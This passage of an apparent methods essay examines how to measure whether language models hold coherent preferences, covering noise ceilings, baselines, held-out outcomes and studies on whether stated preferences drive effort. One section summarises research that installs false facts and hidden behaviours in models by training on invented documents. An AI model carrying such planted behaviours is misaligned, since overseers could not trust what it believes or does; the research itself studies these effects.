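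Flat curves always pass the main test, but they can't explain the whole effect of reasoning on Nano. Without reasoning, at most 25.3% of Nano's curves both rise significantly and never fall. With reasoning, at least 35.0% do, because 58.2% never fall and 76.8% rise significantly. Flat curves also can't explain all of the improvement from Nano to Mini without reasoning, since by the same calculation at least 36.4% of Mini's curves meet both conditions. The published totals aren't enough to determine whether the largest version has fewer such curves than Mini.

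Reasoning makes more difference than size here. Nano with reasoning scores higher than the largest version without it, although Nano's parameters are the same in both modes. This is hard to explain if orderly preferences depend mainly on model size. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes an existing order easier to use rather than creating one. But reasoning lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's score from 79.5% to 70.7%, and it raised the scores of Opus 4.6 and Nemotron-3-Super by only a few points. The reasoning versions also got a different prompt, which told them to take their time, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of reasoning.

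Three sizes from one family can't establish how scale affects coherence. OpenAI doesn't publish their parameter counts, and developers often distill small models from larger ones by training them on the larger models' outputs. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the effect of size hard to isolate, and they speculate that distillation may even make the smaller models more coherent. Their test also differs from held-out accuracy, so the drop from Mini to the largest version doesn't contradict the original chart, but it does show that greater capability needn't improve every kind of consistency.

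Accuracy may no longer differ much between models. The seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, all newer than those in the original study, have average held-out accuracies between 93.4% and 95.6%. The smallest model with a published size, Qwen3.5 9B, scores 93.6%, slightly more than the far larger DeepSeek V3.2. The seven models come from six developers, so this isn't a controlled test of size either, but the results don't suggest that size has a strong effect on accuracy.

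In that study, accuracy varies more by subject than by model. It averages 98.6% for religions and 92.1% for political policies. Outcomes about religions vary in the number of people saved, and the fitted rankings tend to put rescues of 1,000 people at the top and rescues of one person at the bottom. Policies have no such numbers, so easy pairs probably account for much of the gap.

Accuracies vary far more when researchers infer values from ordinary responses. In a research note on the Alignment Forum, Tim used a dataset of 43,960 questions by Zhang and colleagues (2025). Each question lets a model express two values, such as "dramatic craft" and "narrative restraint", and an automated grader scores how strongly the response expresses each. For each model, Tim fitted a Bradley–Terry ranking of 3,302 values, treating every question as a contest between two of them and including an extra term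 for questions whose wording favours one side. He repeated the fit on 50 random splits of the data, holding out 10% of the questions each time.

| Model | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|
| o4-mini | 62.4% |
| o3 | 62.6% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.6% |
| Grok-4 | 88.1% |

In these figures, accuracy doesn't follow capability. OpenAI's o3 is newer and generally more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its accuracy is 23 points lower. GPT-4o scores 63.9% here and 92.0% in the forced choices of the original study, so a model's preferences can look much more orderly on one kind of question than on another.

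These rankings don't show that o3 has incoherent values. They are noisy, because an average value appears in only about 27 questions and each question supplies a single graded response instead of twenty answers. A model that tries to honour both values in every response will also produce many near ties. Accuracy also depends on the spread of a model's fitted scores. The fitted gap between "dramatic craft" and "narrative restraint" is 1.73 for GPT-4.1-mini and 7.10 for Grok-4, which correspond to win rates of 85% and 99.9%. A chooser with perfectly ordered preferences could go from o4-mini's accuracy to Grok-4's if its spread-to-noise ratio rose from about 0.4 to about 2.5. The low scores may therefore belong to models with weak or balanced values. The rankings also don't control for size or training any better than the original chart.

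Larger models may have different preferences from smaller ones, rather than the same preferences expressed more sharply. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) compares models of different sizes within families such as Qwen and Mistral on simulated demand for air travel from US airports. Models of different sizes agree very little on the most popular destinations, and the paper concludes that larger models don't simply refine smaller ones. Travel demand differs from preferences between states of the world, but if the result carries over, small and large models differ partly in what they choose, not only in how sharply they express their preferences.

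Capable models can also respond weakly to changes in the stakes. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) tests eight models on six kinds of trade-off in which one option always earns the most points. The scenario's intensity had a statistically significant relation to the choice in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and trade-off, and only 15 of those 23 had a switching point within the tested range. The other 25 combinations may still be coherent, because a model that takes the points at every intensity is consistent. But its choices, like the flat curves in the ladder study, reveal little about its preferences.

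To isolate the effect of size, a developer would have to train models of different sizes on the same data, with the same post-training and no distillation. Researchers could then compare the models' accuracy at equal decisiveness and check whether accuracy on plain factual questions rises just as fast.

### Do the answers guide what models do?

Even if larger models give more coherent answers, those answers may not reflect how the models act. Mazeika and colleagues offer some evidence that they do. Their utility maximization score is how often a model names its highest-utility option when asked open questions, such as the one about saving a painting from a fire. The score rises with scale and exceeds 60% for the largest models.

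That test is demanding in one way, because a model fails if it names its second choice, even when its top two are nearly equal. But some of the rise in accuracy may come from knowledge, since a model can't name a painting it has never read about. Critics also objected online that the test compares two ways of asking for a preference. Naming a painting doesn't save it or require the model to give anything up, so agreement between the two shows that the stated preferences are consistent, not that the model acts on them.

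The group's retraining experiment points in the same direction. Training on the votes of simulated citizens brought Llama-3.1-8B's forced choices much closer to the citizens' majority, while its utility maximization score fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. The group describes utility maximization as mostly preserved, which is fair, but the large change in forced choices did not bring the open answers closer to them.

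*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, from June 2026, tests whether models work harder for outcomes they claim to prefer. The fitted utilities had all passed the 85% accuracy threshold, averaging 94.4%. The researchers then gave the seven models four writing tasks: essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on technical failures, and Chinese-to-English translations.

The prompt describes each task as a competition in which a sponsor will fund a particular outcome if the model's text wins. The outcome comes from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and the bottom third in the other, with everything else unchanged. Three other language models judge which text is better, seeing the pair in both orders but not the promised outcome. The experiment has 75 comparisons for every combination of model, task and domain, or 8,400 in total.

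If the fitted preferences worked as incentives, the text written for the preferred outcome should usually win. The researchers ran several other contrasts to check that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges could detect the difference. All rates in the table exclude ties.

| Contrast | Win rate of the first version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome against low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
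| Instruction to make a maximum effort against none | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred outcome did not reliably improve the text in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the instruction to make an effort reliably improved it in 25. The instruction also lengthened essays by about 17 words on average and failure reports by about 66, whereas the preferred outcome lengthened them by 0.3 and 1.6 words.

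The high and low outcomes come from opposite ends of each ranking, so uncertainty about the order of closely ranked outcomes doesn't explain the null result. Larger utility gaps didn't reliably raise the win rate either. The group with the largest gaps had the highest rate, at 57.3%, but the researchers attribute this to political policies that the models rank very low and seem to write worse texts for.

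A small effect remains possible, because the judges reached no decision on more than half of the 8,400 pairs and the interval for the rest allows a win rate of up to 53.6%. But an effect that small would be hard to reconcile with these preferences being strong goals.

Texts written under the effort instruction easily beat the baseline texts, so the models had room to improve. This answers the objection that models trained to give good answers may already do their best, which would leave no room for an incentive to work. Texts written for high-utility outcomes won only 48.6% of comparisons with the same baseline texts.

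Another objection is that the models may not believe in the sponsor. The researchers reply that harmful outcomes lowered quality within the same competition framing, and that the models rarely express suspicion in their written reasoning. This is a decent answer, but it proves less than they suggest. Developers train models to avoid contributing to harm, so a description of a harmful project could change the response even if the model doesn't believe in the competition. The prompts also include an instruction to focus solely on the task, which a model could reasonably interpret as an instruction to ignore the prize.

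The most serious difficulty is that developers may want equal effort. A conscientious translator works as carefully for a client whose cause she dislikes as for one she admires, but she may still have firm preferences about which cause should succeed. Those preferences would affect her vote or her donations, not the quality of her translations. The study therefore gives strong evidence that fitted utilities don't act as incentives in writing tasks, but much weaker evidence that they have no influence on behaviour. The researchers make the narrower claim that coherent choices shouldn't count as evidence of incentive value. They also note that cost kept them from testing the latest frontier models.

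Other work suggests that models' preferences influence some kinds of behaviour more than others. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports Slama and colleagues' (2026) finding that models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusal patterns, but had mixed or no effects on their task performance.

Tim tested whether his value rankings predict behaviour in longer conversations. He used Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one AI system questions another and grades its conduct. Across 20 pairs of values, the models usually favoured the value that ranked higher for them. The agreement was weakest for GPT-4.1-mini, where the gaps between the paired values tended to be smaller. The rankings came from free responses, which may be why they carry over to conversations better than forced choices do.

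Tim rewrote borderline requests to appeal to a model's highest-ranked values, and this generally made the model no more likely to comply. The one exception was Grok-4 on a set of machine-written requests (p = 0.02), which could easily be chance given the number of comparisons. Tim's explanation is that training instils something like firm rules about refusals, which override the model's other values.

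## How can coherence be measured without easy pairs deciding the result?

Ladders of improved outcomes and tests of stochastic transitivity need specially designed questions, but ordinary forced choices can also support a fairer test. This test has multiple steps, several of which need no new data. Each step removes one distortion but leaves others, so none is enough alone.

### Accuracy by size of gap

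The simplest improvement is to group the held-out pairs by how far apart their outcomes are and report accuracy for each group. Adding extreme outcomes such as asteroid strikes then puts more pairs into the group with the largest gaps, but doesn't change the accuracy on close pairs.

The gaps should come from data other than the choices under test. Suppose a model always picks a kayak over $500,000, the $500,000 over an asteroid strike, and the asteroid strike over the kayak. A Thurstonian model fitted to these three choices gives all three outcomes the same mean, because each wins once and loses once. The fitted gaps are therefore zero, and a researcher might excuse the cycle as indecision between similar outcomes. In a longer list, outcomes that a model treats haphazardly all win about half their comparisons, so their fitted means end up close together in the middle of the scale. If the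 gaps come from the same choices, the finding that a model errs only on close pairs is partly true by construction.

If one half of the choices is used to estimate the gaps and the other half to make the predictions, chance errors that push two outcomes too far apart no longer affect both. But the cycle above would appear in both halves, and neither fit would show it. To expose it, researchers need a different kind of data, such as 0-to-100 ratings of single outcomes, people's judgments, or real quantities like dollars and lives.

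Brocai and Becker took their gaps from human judgments, but they point out that the essay grades are a rough measure, because two essays with the same grade may be equally good or may differ by less than a grade. Human ratings also reflect how far apart two items are for humans, so a pair in the "close" group may not be close for the model.

Each group needs enough pairs to estimate its accuracy precisely. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* fixes its held-out pairs before adaptive sampling begins, which is good practice. But a group with a tenth of those pairs would contain only 46 to 70 per domain, and an accuracy of 60% would have a standard error of 6 to 7 percentage points. It would be better to test extra close pairs and then weight each group by its share of the full list.

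A small estimated gap can also be imprecise. Wijaya and colleagues calculate both the size and the variance of each estimated difference between two molecules. The same calculation would separate pairs that are close from pairs with too little data.

Sorting pairs by gap doesn't explain why accuracy is low on close pairs. An accuracy of 60% could mean that the model changes its answer when asked about the same pair again, or that it gives the same answer each time but its answers across pairs don't fit a single ranking.

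### Correcting for the noise ceiling

Repeated questions help to distinguish these cases. If a model often disagrees with itself about a pair, no predictor can do well on it. The noise ceiling is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, and the corrected score is

(accuracy − 50%) / (ceiling − 50%)

A score of 0 means the scale does no better than guessing, and 1 means it predicts everything predictable. For GPT-4o, the accuracy is 92.0% and the ceiling is roughly 97%, estimated from the model's average confidence, so the score is 42/47, or 0.89. If a scale predicts 74% of a less decisive model's choices and the ceiling is 75%, the score is 24/25, or 0.96. The second model's choices are much harder to predict, but one ordering accounts for a larger share of what is predictable about them.

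Economists use the same ratio. In *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) divide a theory's reduction in error from a naive forecast by the largest possible reduction, and call the result completeness. They note that 55% accuracy would be a striking success for predicting stock prices but a failure for predicting the position of the Earth. In their data, a leading theory of how people value lotteries is 95% complete, although its mean squared error is 67.38. The best model they tested of how people imitate random sequences is only 24% complete.

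#### Estimating the ceiling

Fudenberg and colleagues estimate the ceiling with a lookup table, which predicts each case from earlier observations of the same case. For forced choices, the table would predict a model's answer to a held-out pair from its other answers to that pair. The prediction and the answer it is scored on must come from different samples. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) likewise notes that completeness requires cross-validation for both the theory's error and the irreducible error.

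Two answers per pair are enough for a rough estimate. Let A be the share of pairs on which two independent answers agree. If the best possible accuracy on a pair is (1 + b)/2, two answers to it agree with probability (1 + b²)/2. Because b lies between 0 and 1, the average of b is at least the average of b² and at most its square root. The ceiling therefore satisfies

A ≤ ceiling ≤ 1/2 + √(2A − 1)/2

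For a Thurstonian chooser with a spread-to-noise ratio of 1, two answers to the same comparison agree 67% of the time. From that agreement rate, the formula puts the ceiling on accuracy between 67% and 79%, and the true ceiling is 75%. If each label is the majority of twenty answers, the same formula applies to how often the majorities of two separate batches of twenty agree.

Neuroscientists who predict brain activity also report a range for the ceiling, the highest accuracy that noise in the data allows. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) takes the upper bound from the best possible fit to all the data, and the lower bound from a fit that leaves out one subject at a time. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) suggests that without repeated answers, a flexible machine-learning algorithm's accuracy can be used to estimate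 the ceiling. But the algorithm may miss predictable patterns, which would make the estimate too low.

A ceiling that is too low makes the corrected score too high. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (2023) estimates the ceiling from ten repetitions of one story, and noise pushes some corrected scores above 1. The risk is greatest when the ceiling is near 50%. At an accuracy of 54%, lowering the ceiling from 55% to 54% raises the score from 0.80 to 1.00.

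The ceiling also depends on what the researchers repeat. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) counts as reproducible everything that could be predicted from a trial's fixed features, and adds that the true ceiling would be lower if only signals shared by most brains counted. Researchers testing language models similarly have to choose whether to vary wording and option order between repetitions. If a model always answers "A", its choices match perfectly when every repetition uses the same order, but only half the time when the order is random. A utility scale can't predict position effects, so a ceiling based on fixed-order repetitions counts them against the scale, while one based on random-order repetitions treats them as noise. Reporting both ceilings would show how much position effects matter.

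#### When the model never changes its answer

The correction has no effect on a perfectly consistent model. Its ceiling is 100%, so the score is twice the accuracy minus 1, and an accuracy of 92% becomes 0.84. A chooser that sorts options into five tiers but gives fixed, arbitrary answers within each tier still scores 0.80, because the correction removes only noise and this chooser has none. The correction also has no effect on almost any model at temperature 0. The tiers become visible only when the correction is combined with the first step, because the corrected score is 0 on pairs from the same tier.

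### A separate probability for every pair

The third step uses the choice frequencies as well as the winner of each pair. It compares the fitted scale with a model that sets each pair's probability to its observed frequency. No model can fit the data better, but this one makes no predictions about new pairs. It also rules out no pattern of choices, and *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) recommends reporting how much a theory rules out alongside how well it predicts.

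If a pair has n answers, observed frequency q and predicted probability p, it adds

2n [ q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ]

to the test statistic. When the scale is correct, the total should be roughly the number of pairs minus the number of free parameters. With the 8,965 pairs and 998 free parameters in *Utility Engineering*, that would be about 7,967.

Frederick Mosteller published the classical test of this kind in 1951. It applies to Thurstone's model with equal noise. The test transforms the observed and fitted proportions so that their sampling errors are about equal, then sums the squared differences between them. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review of the field, also lists later tests for Thurstonian models in which each judge compares many pairs.

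Unlike accuracy, this comparison separates the tier chooser that flips a coin once for each pair within a tier and repeats that answer from the indifferent one that flips again for every question. The scale predicts about 50% for these pairs in both cases. With twenty answers per pair, each pair adds about 1 to the statistic for the indifferent chooser and 27.7 for the one that repeats its answers. The indifferent chooser therefore fits a utility scale, while the one that repeats its answers clearly doesn't.

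Easy pairs can also distort this statistic. When the scale is correct, a pair with a predicted probability of 99.9% adds only about 0.16 on average, because the model nearly always gives the same answer. Many such pairs keep the total far below the textbook threshold and can hide a real misfit among the close pairs. Instead of using that threshold, researchers can simulate many datasets from the fitted scale, refit each one, and see how large the statistic normally gets. They should also report the statistic separately for each size of gap.

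Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, work out how small a departure such a test can detect. They measure the departure by the typical difference between the true choice probabilities and those of the closest equal-noise scale. If each pair of n items is compared k times, the smallest detectable difference is proportional to 1/√(nk), so asking each question four times as often halves it. The theory assumes that answers are independent and that probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, and both assumptions are doubtful for language models.

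Makur and Singh also stress that the test covers only observed pairs, because the data don't show whether the others would fit. In *Utility Engineering*, the test would leave out about 93% of the pairs. The study also has about 179,000 answers, enough to make a trivial misfit statistically significant, so the size of the misfit, measured for example by the average difference in log loss, is more informative than the p-value.

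A calibration check shows the direction of the misfit. Researchers group the held-out pairs by predicted probability and compare that probability with how often the model chose the favoured option. If the scale predicts 75% for a group and the model picks the favoured option 90% of the time, the scale understates how firm the answers are. But calibration can look perfect even when the individual predictions are poor. For the stubborn tier chooser, each pair inside a tier has a choice frequency of 0% or 100%, and these average to the predicted 50%. The likelihood comparison detects this problem because it scores each pair separately.

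### Stronger baselines than a coin flip

A good fit is less impressive if something much simpler does nearly as well. The corrected score can use any baseline:

(accuracy − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

One useful baseline sorts the outcomes into five equal tiers by their win rates in the fitting data. It treats outcomes within a tier as equal, so it gets half of the pairs within a tier right. For the chooser with five real tiers, this baseline is as accurate as the full scale, so the score is 0.

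We can only estimate the baseline for GPT-4o. If a perfectly Thurstonian chooser has a ceiling of 97%, the best scale gets 3% of pairs wrong. Even if all of these lie inside a tier, the scale still predicts about 85% of within-tier pairs correctly, compared with 50% for the five-tier ranking. The ranking would therefore predict between 87% and 90% of all pairs correctly, and GPT-4o's 92.0% would give a score of roughly 0.3 to 0.5, much lower than 0.89. The real baseline may be lower, since GPT-4o falls short of that ceiling, and it would be easy to calculate from the original data.

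Rating each outcome as either good or bad is an even simpler baseline. If half the outcomes are good, these ratings predict 75% of a perfectly ordered model's choices. Researchers can collect them one outcome at a time, without any forced choices. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* similarly uses a baseline that depends only on the characteristics of the lotteries and needs no training data.

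As a separate test, researchers can predict a model's choices from another model's utilities. If these predict the choices about as well as the model's own utilities do, the accuracy mostly comes from values that the two models share. By the arcsine formula for two correlated scales, the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would rank 94% of pairs the same way, but Sanders and Donald Trump would do so for only 54%.

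The baseline can be much weaker on other lists. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) fits separate utilities for six personas and the ordinary assistant on 6,000 tasks. No two of these utilities have a correlation above 0.51 in absolute value, so by the same formula, one persona's scale would order at most about 67% of pairs the same way as another's. An accuracy of 85% on these tasks would be much more informative about a particular persona than the same accuracy on a list where all the scales agree.

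Comparison with these baselines shows how much of the accuracy requires a detailed scale specific to the model. Losing to them doesn't prove incoherence, because a model can share its values with every other model and still be perfectly coherent.

### Leaving out whole outcomes

Biologists who predict protein interactions face a similar problem with held-out pairs. *An integration of deep learning with feature embedding for protein–protein interaction prediction* follows Park and Marcotte in dividing test pairs into three classes, depending on whether the training data contain both proteins, one of them or neither. Held-out pairs in preference studies almost always belong to the first class, since both items appear in the training data.

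Researchers could set aside 100 of the 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* before fitting. This would split the possible pairs into 79,800 with no set-aside outcomes, 40,000 with one and 4,950 with two.

Predicting preferences about a new outcome requires extra information, usually a rule that turns the outcome's description into a utility. The rule could use the model's internal activations, as linear probes do, or ratings from people, or features such as the number of lives saved. Wijaya and colleagues combine such a rule with pairwise comparisons. Each unmeasured molecule starts with an estimate based on its chemical features, and a penalty keeps its final value near that estimate unless the pairwise rankings support a different value. A new outcome with no comparisons would keep its starting estimate.

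Scores usually drop in this kind of test. *Evaluation of knowledge graph embedding approaches for drug-drug interaction prediction* concludes that its evaluation was flawed because the same drugs appeared in training and test pairs, and treats the lower scores on new drugs as the realistic ones. *Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction* links inflated performance claims in such tasks to a lack of standard, unbiased tests.

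One problem is that a predictor can use how often each item tends to win without learning why. *DTI-Voodoo*, which predicts the proteins that a drug acts on, includes a deliberately naive classifier that uses only the number of known partners of each drug and protein. Such counts help with familiar items but not with new ones. The equivalent for preferences is to predict whichever outcome won more often in the fitting data.

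Holding out outcomes removes this reliance on past wins, but it tests whether values follow a general rule, which coherence doesn't require. Someone with a firm, transitive but eccentric ranking of 500 objects might be impossible to predict on the 501st. Low accuracy may also mean that the predictive rule uses the wrong features. High accuracy can still come from easy pairs, since almost any rule will rank a held-out disaster below a held-out windfall, so the results again need to be sorted by the size of the gap between outcomes. Similar outcomes should be held out together, because it is easy to tell roughly where $600,000 belongs on a scale that already includes $500,000 and $800,000.

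### Comparing models at equal gaps

Comparisons between models should use the same pairs, temperature and prompts, and the same rules for ties and unusable answers. Even then, one model may have more close pairs than another if closeness is measured relative to each model's own noise.

Suppose two models' scales each predict 60% of close pairs and 98% of far pairs correctly. If 20% of the first model's pairs are close and 50% of the second's are, their overall accuracies are 90% and 79%. Weighting each model's results to an even mix of close and far pairs gives 79% for both. Demographers make the same kind of adjustment when they compare two countries' death rates as if both had the same age distribution.

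Medical researchers can control for differences by choosing which cases to compare. *Paired evaluation of machine-learning models characterizes effects of confounders and outliers* examines how models score pairs of test samples. One of its examples is predicting the severity of Alzheimer's disease, where age is a confounder. It finds that small changes in the pairing can reveal effects that don't show up in standard evaluations. But neither pairing nor weighting helps if two models have no comparable cases. If a weak model has almost no pairs with a large gap, its accuracy on such pairs can't be estimated reliably.

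Matching may also remove part of what researchers want to measure. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as part of coherence. If it is, comparing choosers on pairs with equal utility gaps relative to noise hides a real difference between them, much as comparing smokers and non-smokers with equally healthy lungs would hide much of the harm from smoking. After exact matching, every perfectly Thurstonian chooser gets the same score, whether its choices hardly ever change when a comparison is repeated or change constantly.

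If outside data such as human ratings determine which pairs are close, two models tested on the same list face the same mixture of close and easy pairs, but the more decisive model can still score higher. Matching pairs by the gap between the options relative to each model's noise tests only whether one model's choices follow a single order more closely than another's when both are equally hard to predict. It seems best to report decisiveness separately alongside that result, so that readers who count it as part of coherence can include it.

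### Decisiveness as its own statistic

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (October 2026) reports decisiveness separately. It studies a method it calls grafting, which changes what a language model believes by training on invented documents. Researchers usually train the finished assistant on such documents, which can damage its other beliefs and preferences. Grafting instead trains the earlier pre-trained model on them and adds the resulting change in weights to the finished assistant.

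To measure damage to preferences, the researchers fit a utility scale with equal noise and calculate μ-decisiveness, the average of

|2P(x ≻ y) − 1|

over all 124,750 pairs, where P is the fitted probability. It is 0 if the scale predicts an even split on every pair and 100% if it predicts certainty.

| Model and training | Before training | Documents on finished assistant | Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
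| Qwen3-14B, hidden behaviours | 65.3% | 33.4% | 44.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, hidden behaviours | 84.8% | 41.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one hidden behaviour | 67.7% | 56.8% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, false facts | 65.3% | 30.6% | 60.1% |

Grafting installed the false facts slightly less strongly than ordinary training did. That doesn't explain the difference, because an earlier checkpoint from the ordinary training, with the facts installed about as strongly as in the grafted model, still scored only 33.1%. The comparison is harder to interpret for the hidden behaviours in Llama-3.3-70B, because the grafted models also displayed those behaviours much less.

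The paper calls these drops a loss of preference coherence, but they could have more than one cause. If the fitted probabilities are right, the best possible accuracy on single answers is half of μ-decisiveness plus 50%. For Qwen3-14B with hidden behaviours, ordinary training lowers it from 83% to 67%, which could happen if the answers became noisier but the ranking stayed the same. But μ-decisiveness is calculated from the fitted scale, not directly from the answers. It is also low for a model with firm but haphazard answers, because no order fits the answers well and the fitted scale places the outcomes close together. Comparing μ-decisiveness with the average confidence of the answers would separate these causes. If confidence stays high while μ-decisiveness falls, the answers have become less orderly.

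Low scores need care because a model that decided each comparison by a coin flip, and kept to the result, would still score roughly 16%. Each item appears in about 50 comparisons, and the scale fits some of the chance wins. In one experiment, the researchers did the post-training themselves with far less data than a developer would use, and all four versions of the model scored between 11% and 18%. The differences between those scores are weak evidence about how orderly the preferences are. The paper's confidence intervals also don't correct for order effects or for variation between training runs.

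The paper also defines a cycle measure, which averages the probability of a cycle over 1,000 triads of neighbours in the fitted ranking. This excludes easy pairs, but neighbours among 500 items are so close that a coherent model with noisy answers would choose between them almost at random. Its cycle probability would be near 25%, the same as for a model with firm but arbitrary choices.

### A worked example with invented data

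The numbers in this example are invented. Two models, P and Q, answer the same 1,000 held-out pairs, and each prediction is scored against a single answer. Based on people's ratings of the individual outcomes, 300 pairs are close, 300 are medium and 400 are far. The ceilings come from repeated questions, and the five-tier baseline comes from each model's fitting data.

| Pairs | P: accuracy | P: ceiling | P: five tiers | Q: accuracy | Q: ceiling | Q: five tiers |
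|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close (300) | 58% | 98% | 54% | 70% | 72% | 58% |
| Medium (300) | 90% | 99% | 88% | 84% | 86% | 80% |
| Far (400) | 99% | 100% | 99% | 94% | 95% | 94% |
| All (1,000) | 84.0% | 99.1% | 82.2% | 83.8% | 85.4% | 79.0% |

The overall accuracies are almost identical, so on their own they would make the two models look equally coherent. Sorting the pairs by gap shows that P is easier to predict on medium and far pairs, while Q is easier to predict on close ones.

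Relative to the noise ceiling, P scores 34.0/49.1, or 0.69, and Q scores 33.8/35.4, or 0.95. The difference is much larger on close pairs, where P scores 8/48, or 0.17, and Q scores 20/22, or 0.91. P nearly always repeats its answer on these pairs, but the scale barely predicts those answers. Q often changes its answer, but when it favors one option, the scale usually predicts which one.

P looks even weaker when the baseline is the five-tier ranking. The full scale predicts only 18 more of P's 1,000 answers than the five tiers do, so P's score over this baseline is 1.8/16.9, or 0.11. For Q, the full scale predicts 48 more answers, and the score is 4.8/6.4, or 0.75. P is still the better choice for someone who wants a model that would reliably avoid a catastrophe, because its far pairs are predictable 99% of the time. But Q's utilities would be a much better basis for an exchange rate between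 two similar goods, even though Q's answers vary more.
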